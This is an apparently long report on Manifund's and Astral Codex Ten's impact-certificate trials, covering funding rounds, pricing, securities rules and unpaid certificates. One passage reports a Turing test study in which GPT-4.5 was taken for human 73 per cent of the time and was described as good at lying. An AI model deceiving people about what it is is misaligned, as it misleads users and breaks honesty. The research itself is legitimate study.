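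Alexander's offer allowed more time to judge the results, but its maximum price of $10,000 removed most of the reward for a very large success, which made waiting less attractive. If the project was likely to either succeed completely or fail completely, waiting made sense only with a chance of success above 10 per cent. Even Abramovitch put the chance of a million-dollar success at 5 to 10 per cent, which was worth between $500 and $1,000 at the maximum price.

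Mehta seems to have accepted Alexander's offer for his own share, while Saldanha kept his. Manifund's record of Mehta's account lists $3,000 from the first sale and $500 from a later sale of certificates. Halfway through the round, Mehta had offered another quarter of the project for $1,500, which valued the whole project at $6,000. At that valuation, $3,000 buys half. If Mehta kept the other half, Alexander's offer would have paid him exactly $500 for it. Some months later, Mehta posted news of a finished prototype, hoping that Saldanha could still profit from the certificates he held.

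The marketplace opened, and in *Piloting Journalism Impact Certificates, a new blockspace frontier*, Mehta reported that 13 supporters had bought $125 of certificates since the launch. He put the funding from Alexander's round at $1,000 and mentioned no later purchase. Saldanha's half could have been sold without Mehta mentioning it, but sales of $125 would have given Alexander little reason to pay more than his first offer. On that evidence, the four sceptical judges were more accurate than Abramovitch, although a project correctly estimated to have a 5 per cent chance of success will still usually fail.

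### Judging results after six months

Mehta's project was the most obvious case of unfinished work, but the judges had a similar difficulty with Morawski's classes. The classes had taken place, but whether they did any good depended on what the students would do over the following decades.

Alexander tried to estimate the value of the classes. If Morawski taught 60 students a year for three years and 5 per cent became committed to effective altruism or the related rationality movement, that would produce nine new members. Perhaps half would have joined anyway, leaving about four. One of them might pledge a tenth of their lifetime income to charity and another might have a useful career, each worth about $100,000, so the classes seemed to be worth at least $100,000. Alexander distrusted this result because the same reasoning would make recruitment better than almost any other use of money,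 and because the classes had little to do with forecasting. Most of the judges settled on between $5,000 and $10,000.

One reader objected that Alexander was making up the numbers and that nobody could check them without following the students for decades. Alexander largely agreed, but said that every grantmaker has this problem. He already knew that 60 students had come, whereas someone deciding on a grant in March would have had to guess. This removes the uncertainty about whether a project will get started, but leaves most of the uncertainty about what it will achieve.

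Other readers worried about how this would affect investors' choices. If judges pay for expected growth, investors have to predict which projects the judges will expect to grow, and a project with good publicity may do better than one with good results. If judges pay only for past results, investors will avoid projects that take a long time to produce them. One reader pointed out that a short deadline might suit work on a current epidemic but would be a poor way to fund work on preventing human extinction. Alexander compared the September sale to an early investor selling to a later one, and said he had kept the round short to learn from it quickly.

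Chen had expected to spend his time comparing different kinds of good, such as a widely read blog post and a piece of software, but he mostly checked whether founders had delivered what they promised. He thought any of his dollar values could be wrong by a factor of two, and had more confidence in his ranking of the projects. He also noticed that the amount a project had raised, or the time its founder had spent on it, influenced his estimates. This weakens the case for judging results, because a retroactive funder who pays according to cost gives investors little reason to look for unusually productive projects.

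### Why Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10

Ratings of the round ranged from 4 to 9 out of 10. The investor who had lost about a quarter of his $2,000 gave it 9, because the organisers had paid about as much as investors spent and had taken none of the risk. Manifund gave it 7 in its review of the year, Chen gave it 6, and Alexander gave it 4.

Alexander was pleased that the market had worked at all. Founders received money and some produced good work, nobody found a loophole that would force him to pay out unlimited sums, and no one complained of being cheated. His main criticism was that he and Chen disagreed with the investors' choices. They were the buyers whose opinions investors were trying to predict, so he considered the disagreement "pretty damning". Chen felt that investors, including himself, had not been very good at picking winners. He also thought Alexander had chosen better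 projects on his own in the first ACX Grants, although those grants were larger and may have attracted more capable people.

Alexander was also troubled that investors had spent more than the judges thought the projects were worth, but he admitted that he would have felt "ripped off" if he had paid investors much more than they put in. A reader objected that if a project does $21,000 of good, it is better for the world if it cost $1,000 than $20,500, and the buyer should be glad to pay the full value either way. An organiser replied that most of these projects would probably have happened without the market, and that ordinary grants would have covered them at cost.

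OPTIC's finances support that reply to some extent. According to its report on Manifund, the tournament received $2,100 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker associated with effective altruism, on top of the $3,901 from investors. It had $792 left after paying its costs and setting aside $3,000 for prizes. Open Philanthropy's *OPTIC Forecasting* records a separate grant of $39,000 for student competitions, about ten times what the investors had paid. Conventional funders were evidently willing to support this kind of work.

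Alexander's last reason for the low score was that the market was "in many ways fake". Investors could sell to essentially one buyer, who would buy on one date and had a limited budget no matter how well the projects did. He wrote that no one would want a stock market with those rules, and that the trial had succeeded only by the least ambitious standard possible.

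## Who could invest, and whether certificates were traded

Only people with high incomes or considerable wealth could buy certificates in the forecasting mini-grants, and they rarely resold them before the judges set a price. In later rounds, Manifund opened investment to everyone on condition that profits went to charity, and tried to increase trading by building a system that let people trade certificates at any time. It also offered certificates in two essay contests, where investors could count on the prizes being paid.

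### Why a certificate may be a security

In the United States, anyone who sells securities to the public normally has to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give buyers detailed information. Securities include shares, bonds and investment contracts, a broad category that courts identify with the Howey test, named after a 1946 Supreme Court case. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), restates the test as requiring that people invest money in a common enterprise and expect a profit from the efforts of others.

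Domenic Denicola's stake in the OPTIC tournament seems to meet the US legal definition of a security. Denicola put in money, shared gains and losses with the other investors in proportion, and could profit only if the founders ran a good tournament. Calling the stake an impact certificate makes no difference, because the Supreme Court has held that the economic reality of a transaction matters more than its name. A philanthropist who buys certificates at the end and keeps them expects no profit, so the legal difficulty mainly concerns the investors.

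A lawyer whom Alexander consulted in 2022 reached a similar conclusion. According to Astral Codex Ten, the lawyer considered impact certificates unregistered securities, which people may legally sell in the United States to accredited investors. The Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also obtained an opinion that impact markets were legal if they admitted only accredited investors. Alexander had limited confidence in this opinion because he thought the lawyers worked for FTX, which had since collapsed. He wrote that he and Manifund had decided to comply with the law as best they could and see what happened. If the government told them to stop, they would refund investors up to the first $20,000.

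### Accredited investors and charitable dollars

According to the SEC's *Accredited Investors*, a person can qualify as an accredited investor with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse, and a reasonable expectation of earning as much this year. A person can also qualify with a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home, or with certain professional licences in finance. One reason for the rule is that such people can supposedly judge an investment for themselves or afford to lose the money, so they don't need the protection of a registered sale.

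The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calculates that the rule keeps more than 87 per cent of Americans out of private investments. Eligible investors in the mini-grants still had to hear about them and, if Manifund asked, send a bank or tax statement. Alexander expected the first investors to be people like Google engineers interested in effective altruism, some of whom might have a hidden talent for choosing charities. He hoped venture capital firms would eventually invest, because they have more money and could build lasting expertise.

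Manifund's other solution was to stop investors from taking a private profit. When the Manifold Community Fund opened in November 2023, investors no longer had to be accredited. Their share of any prize went into a charity balance on the site, which they could donate or invest in another project but not withdraw. Founders could still withdraw their payments as cash. Manifund attributes the restriction on investors to "legal reasons", presumably because someone who can never withdraw a profit isn't investing in the expectation of one, so the arrangement would not count as a security under the Howey test.

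Investing charitable dollars weakens both the hope of gain and the fear of loss, which were supposed to make investors choose carefully. Suppose someone pays $1,000 for a certificate and a philanthropist later buys it for $2,000. An accredited investor in the mini-grants would have had $2,000 to spend, less tax on the gain, while someone investing through a charity balance can only give the $2,000 away. If the project fails, the accredited investor is $1,000 poorer, but a donor who had already set the money aside for charity loses only the chance to donate it elsewhere.

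They still give a donor some reason to choose projects well. Someone who cares about malaria would rather have $2,000 for malaria charities than $1,000. Such a donor may even accept risks that a private investor would refuse. The second $1,000 buys about as many bed nets as the first, whereas a second $1,000 of private spending usually matters less to the spender. But the donor could also give the original $1,000 to a malaria charity immediately, so investing it makes sense only if the donor wants to support the project anyway or expects to sell the certificate for more than it cost.

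The tax treatment is better with charitable dollars. Alexander's lawyer had said that certificates would never be tax-deductible, which put accredited investors at a disadvantage to ordinary donors. Money paid into a charity balance counts as a donation to Manifund, so an American donor can deduct it. But charitable dollars are of little use to the venture capital firms Alexander hoped to attract, because a firm can't pay its partners or backers with them.

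If the Cato Institute's figure is right, dropping the wealth test made about eight times as many Americans eligible. But Manifund was disappointed by the low number of investors in both the Manifold Community Fund and the 2024 ACX round. No trial offered a cash profit to the general public. Manifund took away the cash profit when it dropped the wealth test, so the low numbers do not prove that the test had made little difference.

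More people may eventually qualify for a market that pays cash. On September 30, 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on letting people become accredited by passing an exam or holding a credential such as an accountant's licence. An earlier extension to people with professional certifications had little effect; the Cato Institute reports that only 0.01 per cent of accredited investors qualify that way.

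### Waiting for someone to trade with

The rules of the mini-grants let investors keep trading certificates after the auction closed on March 8, 2023, both before and after the judging in September. They could trade only by limit order, an offer to buy or sell at a stated price that stays open until someone accepts it. Someone who wanted $500 for a tenth of a project needed a buyer for a stake in that project at that price.

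Manifund saw very little trading after the first sales in its early rounds and suspected that limit orders were the reason. The small number of owners probably also reduced trading. For example, Benjamin Cosman held every certificate in Max Morawski's classes, so nobody else could sell any, and their price didn't rise when far more students came than Morawski had planned for.

Even if the certificates had had more owners, investors would have had little reason to trade them, because everyone was waiting for the same judges to announce their valuations on one date. An investor who needed money sooner might have wanted to sell, but that was unlikely with only a few hundred dollars invested.

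### A market maker for the Manifold Community Fund

Manifund ran a trial called the Manifold Community Fund from November 2023 to February 2024. Manifold offered up to $30,000 for work that would help its betting site or the site's users, such as podcasts, software and blog posts. Investors could use dollars or mana, the site's play money.

Once a project had raised enough to start, Manifund set up an automated market maker, a program that holds money and some of the project's certificates and trades with anyone who wants to buy or sell. Manifund explained that investors could then trade at any time, and founders could sell more certificates if they needed more money.

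The market-making program sets its price by a formula. In one common design, the number of certificates it holds multiplied by the amount of money it holds stays constant. Suppose the program holds 10 per cent of a project and $200, a product of 2,000. Its starting price is $200 divided by 10, or $20 for each per cent, which values the whole project at $2,000. If an investor buys 2 per cent, the program has 8 per cent left. Its money has to rise to $250 to keep the product at 2,000, so the investor pays $50. The price is now $31.25 for each per cent, which values the project at $3,125.

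If an investor instead sells 2.5 per cent to the program at the start, the program then holds 12.5 per cent and needs only $160, so it pays the investor $40. The valuation falls to $1,280. Investors can trade without waiting for a partner, but when the program holds so little money, a single small trade can change the price substantially.

The market maker increased trading, but its prices were too high for every project. Manifund thought this might be because nobody could sell short. On a stock market, someone who thinks a share is overpriced can borrow it, sell it, and buy it back later for less. On Manifund, people who thought a project was overpriced could act on that view only if they already owned some of its certificates. If two people think a project is worth $4,000 and eight think it is worth $500, the two will buy at $2,000 and push the price up. The other eight have nothing to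 sell, so the price reflects only the optimists' opinion.

People who already owned certificates could have lowered the price by selling, but they would not have earned much. In the example, 10 per cent of the project is worth $200 at the starting price, but selling that share to the program would bring in only $100 because the price falls as the sale proceeds.

The market maker also raised the price at the first sale, because the founder had to supply its certificates and money. Suppose a founder needs $600 and is willing to give up half of the certificates. Without a market maker, the founder can sell that half for $600, a valuation of $1,200. If a market maker takes 10 per cent of the certificates and an equal value in money, the founder has only 40 per cent left to sell and must raise more than $600. At a valuation of $2,000, the 40 per cent brings in $800, of which $600 pays for the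 work and $200 goes to the market maker. The valuation is two thirds higher for the same project, so investors need a correspondingly larger payment at the end to break even.

Manifund concluded that the extra trading did not justify these drawbacks. The market maker distorted the first price and later prices were still too high, even though trading is supposed to make prices more informative.

Manifund also dropped the auction for this fund, hoping to make the first sale easier to understand, but the change seemed to confuse people more than the auction had. Founders chose how much to raise and offered certificates at the corresponding valuation, so their minimum and target were the same. A founder who asked for $300 could no longer receive more if investors were enthusiastic, and one who asked for $1,000 might receive nothing.

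### Monthly offers and unfunded winners

Investors in the mini-grants had waited about six months for a single judgment. In the Manifold Community Fund, the Manifold team planned to evaluate projects on the 15th of December, January and February, and to offer to buy certificates each time. Each offer was meant to set a minimum price, since holders could accept it or wait for a better one.

Nobody accepted an offer until the final round. The evaluators counted only what a project had achieved so far, while a certificate also covered what it would achieve later. Manifund's *Manifold Community Fund* gives the example of a podcast that might earn $1,000 for two episodes by mid-January and $2,000 for four more by mid-February. Someone who sold all the podcast's certificates for $1,000 in January would give up the $2,000 expected in February. Selling a separate certificate for each month's work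 would have avoided this, but investors would have had even more certificates to price.

The monthly evaluations gave founders useful feedback, because evaluators usually explained their figures. But evaluation took a long time and the team did not enjoy it. Fewer members took part each month, and they finished the last evaluation a month late.

Investors had more guidance on prices than they had in the mini-grants. Manifold said it would be happy to pay about $2 for each real person who joined the site, $300 for a high-quality blog post promoting it, and $100 for software that would have taken one of its own engineers an hour. It warned that these figures were rough and that founders should not focus on them too narrowly. The fund still attracted fewer investors than Manifund wanted, so uncertainty about the judges can't have been the only thing keeping investors away.

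Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects, an average of about $1,300. It was especially pleased with improvements to Manifold's code by a contributor called Case and with updates to Calibration City, a site that measures the accuracy of prediction markets. The projects it considered best had raised no money from investors in advance. They could still receive payments because Manifund had changed the rule that excluded the Base Rate Times from the mini-grants.

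Investors contributed nothing to the fund's best results, and Manifund took this as a sign that an ordinary prize would have worked just as well. Investors may have overlooked the best projects, or the people behind those projects may not have needed investors. The second explanation is plausible for much of this work. Manifold told founders to expect to spend at least ten hours on a project, and many people can spare ten hours without first raising money. Existing projects were also eligible, and Manifund had named Calibration City as an example of good community work when it announced the fund. The trial left Manifund less favourable to impact markets for this kind of work.

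### Selling shares in an essay prize

Manifund first tried certificates in 2023, with Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. It did not need to find a retroactive funder because Open Philanthropy had already committed to paying for good essays. The contest offered $225,000 for essays on either how likely it was that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, or how likely humanity would be to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if it arrived by 2070. AGI is roughly AI as capable as a human across most intellectual work. A panel of Open Philanthropy employees would award two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 to the essays that most informed their thinking.

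This trial was the closest to AI safety research, although investors bought shares in a possible prize and did not fund a research project. In an example from Manifund, Alice sells Bob 20 per cent of her potential winnings for $1,000. If she wins $25,000, she pays Bob $5,000 and keeps the other $20,000. If she wins nothing, she still keeps Bob's $1,000. There was no auction, and authors and accredited investors could trade immediately at any price they agreed on.

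The main attraction for authors was insurance, because an author who sold part of a possible prize would receive some money whether or not the essay won. Critics of earlier effective-altruist contests had complained that good essays just below the winners earned nothing, even when they had taken a lot of work. People could also describe an essay before writing it and see whether investors offered enough to make the work worthwhile. Manifund suggested that authors start by selling 10 to 20 per cent, and offered to buy 5 per cent of every good-faith submission for $50.

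Manifund advised pricing essays by their chance of winning. An author with a 5 per cent chance at each of the three sizes of prize would expect $5,625 on average, so the essay's valuation should be around $5,000. This turned out to be high for a typical entry. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions, an average of $1,667 in prize money per essay. Investors who bought shares in average essays at a $5,000 valuation would have lost two thirds of their money. At that average, the 5 per cent shares for which Manifund offered $50 were worth about $83, though a fixed price for every essay most attracts authors who least expect to win.

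Few authors used the site. Open Philanthropy let them sell shares of their winnings there but was not a formal partner, and posting an essay on Manifund did not enter it in the contest. To get the market started, Manifund posted some promising essays itself and invited their authors to claim the certificates. The account it used, Manifund's *AI Worldviews*, lists seven essays and shows only one trade, a 30-cent test.

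None of the winning essays came through Manifund, so investors in this round received no prize money. In their *YC W24 Application* to the startup investor Y Combinator, Manifund's founders wrote that the round "didn't get much engagement". Manifund later said it received few submissions because it had not secured an official partnership in time.

Manifund's official partner for its next contest was ChinaTalk, whose newsletter and podcast had an audience of more than 35,000. ChinaTalk agreed to do most of the promotion and organisation, and Manifold paid for its time. The contest offered $6,000 for essays making a bold prediction about China's future, and the top three essayists would also appear on the podcast. Manifold hoped the essays would use its prediction markets.

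Lily Ottinger won the essay contest with "Sino-Soviet Split 2.0". Manifund received fewer submissions than it had hoped for, and most lacked the concrete predictions or markets it wanted. Authors found the certificates confusing and had technical trouble submitting essays on the site. Manifund also admitted the contest had been about its third priority, behind the Manifold Community Fund and ACX Grants.

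The ChinaTalk essay contest attracted no investors, despite a formal partnership. The sums may have been too small to interest anyone. If the three prizes had been equal, an essay with a one in ten chance of winning would have been worth $200, and a one-fifth share would have been worth $40. To find an essay worth buying, an investor would have had to read several and guess the judges' tastes, for a likely profit of a few dollars.

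## Whether promised buyers paid in the 2024 ACX Grants market

In March 2024, Astral Codex Ten (ACX) and Manifund opened an impact market for rejected ACX Grants applicants. Alexander had funded 34 of 351 proposals. He is not a professional grantmaker, and he thought there might be good projects among the other 317, so ACX invited readers to invest in them. If a project did well, philanthropists who had passed it over, including Alexander, could buy its certificates afterwards.

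The 2023 mini-grants covered one subject and had, in effect, a single buyer. The 2024 market accepted almost any kind of project, from AI safety to lawsuits on behalf of chickens, and Alexander named five possible buyers.

### Five buyers without a budget

Saul Munn, a co-founder of the OPTIC tournament, had since joined Manifund. In *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs*, Munn (2024) told investors what each buyer paid for and roughly how much it gave away.

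| Funder | What it pays for | Usual giving |
|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants 2025 | New ways to change complex systems, through technology, institutions or politics | $1–2 million a round |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organisations concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life | $2–33 million a year |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Work on global catastrophic risks, especially from advanced AI and pandemics | $1–5 million a year |
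| Animal Welfare Fund | Neglected regions and species, and research on animal welfare | $0.5–3 million a year |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Projects that help effective altruism to grow and work well | $1–3 million a year |

Munn estimated that the five funders together gave roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. The projects that found investors had a combined starting valuation of about $200,000, so the funders could have bought all of their certificates at that valuation with 4 per cent of a year's giving at the low end of that range. But Munn's profiles of the funders don't include any amount they had promised to spend.

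Most certificates also had fewer than five likely buyers. Alexander warned that the funders worked in fairly specific areas and that an investor might find only one or two interested. Lily Jordan, a consultant to Manifund, recommended a proposed journal of psychiatry and psychology to investors but doubted that either of the two long-term funds would want it.

Manifund's *Info for potential retroactive funders in the ACX Grants 2 Impact Market* said that Manifund would send each funder the project descriptions and the founders' reports at the end of 2024. The funders would then value the projects however they liked and post offers to buy, which investors could accept or refuse. Manifund recommended, but did not require, that funders write down beforehand how they would value projects and how much they expected to pay. According to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024*, the page where people invested,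 the funders had only "expressed interest in giving prizes".

Alexander himself pledged to "try to consider" certificates on an even footing with new applications. Certificates could easily lose that comparison, since a grant to a new applicant makes a project happen, while a certificate pays for one that has already happened. Alexander told investors that if the new applicants were very good, they would win fairly. He also said that he might never run another round and that the other funds might run short of money. This promise was much weaker than the one in 2023, when he had guaranteed $20,000, although the 2024 buyers were much richer.

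Other statements sounded firmer. Munn wrote that the funders would award prizes to successful projects in a year's time. Manifund later reported that all five had agreed to take part and had committed to a way of evaluating projects. An investor could have mistaken that for a commitment to buy them.

### Pricing work that has already succeeded

The pricing rule divided the grant a funder would have made before the work began by the probability of success that the funder would have assumed. In Alexander's example, the Long-Term Future Fund would give $20,000 to an AI safety conference that it thinks has a 50 per cent chance of going well. If an investor buys the certificate instead and the conference goes well, the fund pays $40,000, because a certain success is worth twice as much as an even chance of one.

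If the investor paid $20,000 and the fund was right about the odds, the investment would double half the time and be worthless the other half, so the investor would break even on average. To make a profit, an investor had to pay less than the fund would have granted or find a project whose chances the fund had underestimated. Alexander made investors' odds a little worse by refusing to buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price, because he didn't want to handle requests for tiny amounts. A project that started at $10,000 and turned out to be worth $4,000 would get nothing from him.

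The rule is hard to apply to a project the funder would have refused. When Manifund posted the funder profiles on the EA Forum, a user called Zach gave the example of Bob, whose project costs $10. A funder thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 of good, which makes it worth $1 on average, so the funder refuses. An investor pays for the project anyway, and it succeeds. Because the funder would have granted $0, dividing that amount by the 1 per cent chance of success still gives $0.

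Someone defending the market replied that the funder should pay the full $100, since it would pay nothing for the 99 similar projects that failed, but added that each funder could handle such cases differently. Zach objected that investors might reasonably rely on one method and then find that the funder used a less generous one. This was a serious problem for a market made up of proposals that ACX Grants had refused, because for Alexander, at least, projects like Bob's were the normal case.

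The two methods also give different prices for projects that look good from the start. If a project costs $1 and will certainly do $10 of good, a funder following the first method pays about $1, while one following the second pays the full value of $10. Alexander's launch post did not settle which method to use, though in his example of the Norwegian animal rights law, the charity pays what the law is worth to it, which is the second method.

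Another commenter, who had discussed the design at length with Alexander, worried more about the investors than about the funders, because investors seemed to be taking on risk without any extra return. The commenter still thought opening the market was better than debating it further, but saw a drawback in testing a design that was doubtful in theory. If it failed, nobody would know whether the problem was impact markets in general or this version of them.

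Buying founders' unsold certificates would have made the funders' bill much larger. Investors paid about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000, so founders still held roughly three quarters of the certificates. If the funders had bought every certificate at its starting valuation, with no premium for success, they would have paid about $200,000, including about $150,000 to founders. Grants equal to what the projects had raised would have cost about $50,000.

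A funder may not owe founders this money. Investors have a clearer claim because they paid for the work in the hope of a later sale. A founder who took a risk or worked for low pay also has some claim, and Max Morawski's classes showed in 2023 how odd it looks when a founder gets nothing from a great success. But Zach pointed out that a founder with $1 to spare could set an impossibly high price, sell nothing, do $10 of good and collect the full $10 at the end.

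One of the people Manifund had given $500 to invest answered that ACX Grants had already had the chance to fund the obvious bargains, and that an investor who spotted one it had passed over had earned the profit. Zach replied that a founder could deliberately write a bad application to be refused. The other side finally answered that funders were bound only by honour and could decline to buy from anyone who had manipulated the market. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it works only because funders were free not to buy, which also left honest investors without any guarantee.

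People could also put extra money into ten projects that Alexander had already funded. For these projects, he would buy only the good that the extra money had done, and these investors would have to persuade him of what that was.

### Where the money came from

About 140 of the refused applicants wanted to join the market and qualified for it. When it opened, only 44 had answered Manifund's emails and signed the documents. By the end of March the site listed more than 50 projects.

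Investors brought 12 of the market's projects up to their minimum funding, with about $50,000 in total, or about $4,200 each. By Manifund's count, Alexander's direct grants came to $1.35 million for 33 projects, about $41,000 each. The projects that fell short included growing human blood vessels in a lab, software to explain land use rules, and a study of the economic disruption AGI might cause, according to Manifold's prediction market *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*.

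Halfway through, Manifund noticed that the market was getting little attention and offered people $500 each in charitable dollars to invest. It received 26 applications within a few days and accepted 24. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor who describes himself on the site as a gambler, funded all 24 budgets and gave another $5,000 to a participant called Jason, whose comments had impressed him. The total of $17,000 is close to what Manifund says the group allocated.

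Manifund called this programme a huge success. Participants questioned founders in public and gave detailed feedback, and the 17 who answered a survey rated their enjoyment 3.8 out of 5 on average. But most projects needed more than $500, so participants had to pool funds, and few used the chat channel set up for that purpose. Some found the valuations and the auction extremely confusing. Others strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit, which impact markets rely on investors to do. Participants also risked none of their own money, so the programme was closer to very small-scale regranting than to investment.

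Makiievskyi was also the largest investor whose purchases are easy to trace. His Manifund account lists about $18,400 spent on nine of the round's certificates. Including the budgets he paid for, he spent about $35,000. If nearly all of that went to the 12 funded projects, he supplied around 70 per cent of the market's money. He had separately donated $100,000 to the ordinary ACX Grants, far more than he put into the market.

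Alex Toussaint, one of Alexander's direct grantees, had a plan for anti-mosquito drones that spread on Twitter and attracted many small donations. Manifund had hoped for similar enthusiasm on the impact market, but no project there received it. The variety of subjects may have discouraged investors, because it is hard to compare a book on education with a legal campaign for chickens.

The projects were also a poor sample for comparing a market with grants because, as Manifund pointed out, Alexander had already funded most of the obviously good ones. If the certificates had done worse than the grants, it might have been because investors had to choose from projects he hadn't funded.

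Still, many of the leftover projects were the kind that impact markets are supposed to help. Alexander thought a plan to help migrants start small businesses was a great idea, but turned it down because he didn't feel qualified to judge it. His evaluators were split over a Dutch team's proposal to have AI systems bargain in economic experiments. He rejected a plan to hand out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in Bangalore because a similar project had made people angry, and he hates it when people get angry with him. None of these reasons was a judgment that the project was bad. Investors who knew more than Alexander, or minded criticism less, had an opportunity here, but investors funded fewer than a quarter of the listed projects.

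### The AI safety projects and their results

At least four of the funded projects were connected with AI safety. The most successful was a public Turing test, in which people try to tell by text chat whether they are talking to a human or a computer program. In *Run a public online Turing Test with a variety of models*, Cameron Jones (camrobjones on the site), then a doctoral student in cognitive science at the University of California San Diego, asked for about $5,000. He had already run about 6,000 games with the language model GPT-4 and had closed the site when the bills reached $500 in a month. He thought the games could show how well AI systems deceive people who are on their guard. Jones received $1,999 in ten purchases of $20 to $500, which bought half of the certificates at a valuation of $4,000.

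The new site opened months later than planned, after Jones had finished his doctorate. Each player now talked to a person and a program simultaneously and had to decide which was which. In 2025, Jones and his adviser, Ben Bergen, reported that players took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen believed this was the first evidence that any system had passed a standard five-minute test of this kind. The journal *PNAS* published the paper in 2026. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones described the test as a game about lying and warned that the models seemed to be really good at it.

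On the project's Manifund page, Jones told his supporters that the work would most likely have languished without them. This is good evidence that the market made a difference, though founders have a reason to exaggerate their backers' help when thanking them. The certificates paid for the exploratory games, in which Jones found the prompt that later worked. The two experiments with the main results came afterwards, so a buyer would have had to decide how much of the final paper the certificates covered.

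Jones had estimated a 40 per cent chance of finding a setup that reliably passed. If the Long-Term Future Fund would have given him the $5,000 he wanted, and if it agreed with his estimate, the pricing rule would value the success at $12,500 and the investors' half at about $6,250, three times what they had paid.

Aditya Arpitha Prasad raised $1,000 for the books in Bangalore. Supporters of the idea had noticed that many people first became interested in AI safety through the novel. Prasad had 196 copies printed for about $1,305 and gave many away at AI safety events and after talks on AI risk at two universities in Delhi. In his final report on Manifund, he wrote that people had been slower to ask for copies than he expected and that some of the effort had felt forced. A few readers loved the book, but he concluded that the project did not scale easily and stopped.

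Alex Khurgin raised $2,000 towards a series of videos for the general public, starting with one on the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. In spring 2024 he promised to post the first video within a few weeks. His Manifund account shows no later message about that video.

The fourth project was already finished when it went on sale, like the work in the Impact Purchase. The founder of AI Safety Tokyo, who goes by Blaine, had paid for its first year himself and wanted to sell the credit for it. In his Manifund proposal, he reported 47 weekly study groups with an average of seven people, and 52 different attendees over the year. He counted at least four professionals or academics whom the group had drawn deeply into effective altruism, including one seeking engineering work on safety teams at large AI companies. Investors brought the project to its minimum funding. In a later Manifund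 update, the group said it planned to continue with monthly seminars, mostly for mid-career people.

Blaine based his price on the $60,000 to $95,000 a year that funders paid people to organise university groups. He guessed that the study group had had a 20 per cent chance of doing as well as it did, and admitted he had no basis for that number. Under the pricing rule, a funder that would have given $60,000 at those odds would owe $300,000 for a group that one person had been able to run at his own expense. The price rises as the original chance of success falls, and usually nobody has recorded that chance in advance.

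In a comment on *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*, a reader called Jason doubted from the start that a year was long enough to judge such projects. He gave the examples of a research degree and a gift of books. Funders would know much more about the student in five or ten years, but he couldn't see how they would know more by spring 2025. The effect of the books might be impossible to establish even after twenty years. Investors would then be guessing how grantmakers would see a project a year later, when they had almost the same information.

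Manifund replied that a lot can happen in a year. The student might fail to get into a university or might publish excellent research, and the person with the books might disappear with the money. Investors who wanted a return would also look for the projects they could learn the most about in a year. Prasad's project supports both sides. After about a year, a funder could see that he had delivered the books and that demand was weak, which was useful information not available in March 2024. But no one could tell from his report whether a reader would go on to do useful research.

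The timetable would also have been a problem for the Turing test project. Manifund had planned to collect reports at the end of 2024, before Jones published the result that made the project a success. A funder judging it then would have seen a delayed project with a working website. The funder could have paid for the chance of a good result, but funders were supposed to pay for results that projects had already achieved.

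### What the accounts show about payment

The purchases were due in late 2024 or in 2025. In October 2025, Alexander announced 42 grants in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025*. This round was supposed to consider buying the 2024 certificates, but none of the 42 grants was such a purchase. He wrote that he hadn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet" and would announce them once they happened.

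He may have meant buying the old certificates or selling new ones for the latest refused applicants. In the same sentence, he said he was still trying to interest venture capital firms in a few more projects, so he more likely meant a new market. Either way, he had announced no purchase 19 months after investors put in their money. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2025* has a section for grants but none for certificates, so no new market had opened there either.

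Makiievskyi's account is the best evidence of what investors received, because he held certificates in so many of the projects. By November 2026 it showed only one payment to him for any of them, $5,000 for the psychiatry journal. This was probably a refund and not a retroactive purchase. It was exactly what he had paid, it arrived in the second half of 2024, before the funders were due to review anything, and his account still listed the certificates as his.

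He had received nothing for the other eight projects, on which he had spent about $13,400. These included the book on education ($4,250), the migrants' businesses ($3,250), the chickens ($2,500), Khurgin's videos ($1,500) and the Turing test (about $1,030). The Turing test matters most because its certificates should have been among the easiest to sell. Jones had delivered a striking result on a subject close to the interests of two of the funders, but a major investor still held his share more than a year later.

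One small trade suggests that another investor had given up on the Turing test project well before then. In the second half of 2024, a few months before Jones published, Makiievskyi bought more of its certificates for $50. Judging by the change in his average price, he seems to have received about 7 per cent of the project, which implies a valuation of about $700. Anyone who had bought at the original $4,000 valuation and sold at that price lost more than 80 per cent.

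Neither Prasad's nor Khurgin's account shows any later sale of certificates, but a founder's account would not show a purchase from investors, and Khurgin appears to have sold all of his certificates at the start. As of October 2025, a development copy of Manifund's site listed the certificates that Alexander had bought in 2023 and none from the 2024 market. That copy may have been out of date, and ACX Grants could have paid from a different account.

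Manifold's prediction market *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back* was set to close once all the major funds had announced their decisions, and it was still open in September 2025. Chen mentioned no payments from this round in *What happened to impact markets*, his 2026 retrospective on Manifund's trials.

These posts and accounts, which run to late 2026, show no purchase by any of the five funders. A fund could still have paid an investor or founder directly, without using Manifund, and the four funds other than ACX Grants keep their own payment records. But widespread purchases are unlikely, because Makiievskyi held large shares in several of the funded projects and would almost certainly have received some of the money.

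It is also unclear whether the funds reviewed the projects and declined, or never received the founders' reports. The result for investors was the same, but they would have learned from a refusal what the funders thought of their choices. Alexander expected to begin the next round of ACX Grants in late 2026 or early 2027. He had offered the certificates to future rounds without setting a deadline, so he could still buy them then.

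## Scoring early donors without selling certificates

Investors in the 2024 ACX market were still waiting for a buyer in late 2026. The impactmarkets.io team had run short of buyers in 2022, so it gave up certificates. On the site it opened in 2023, experts still judged projects after the fact, but early backers of projects the experts rated well earned a higher score instead of money. Donors with no time for research could copy the donations of the people with the best scores.

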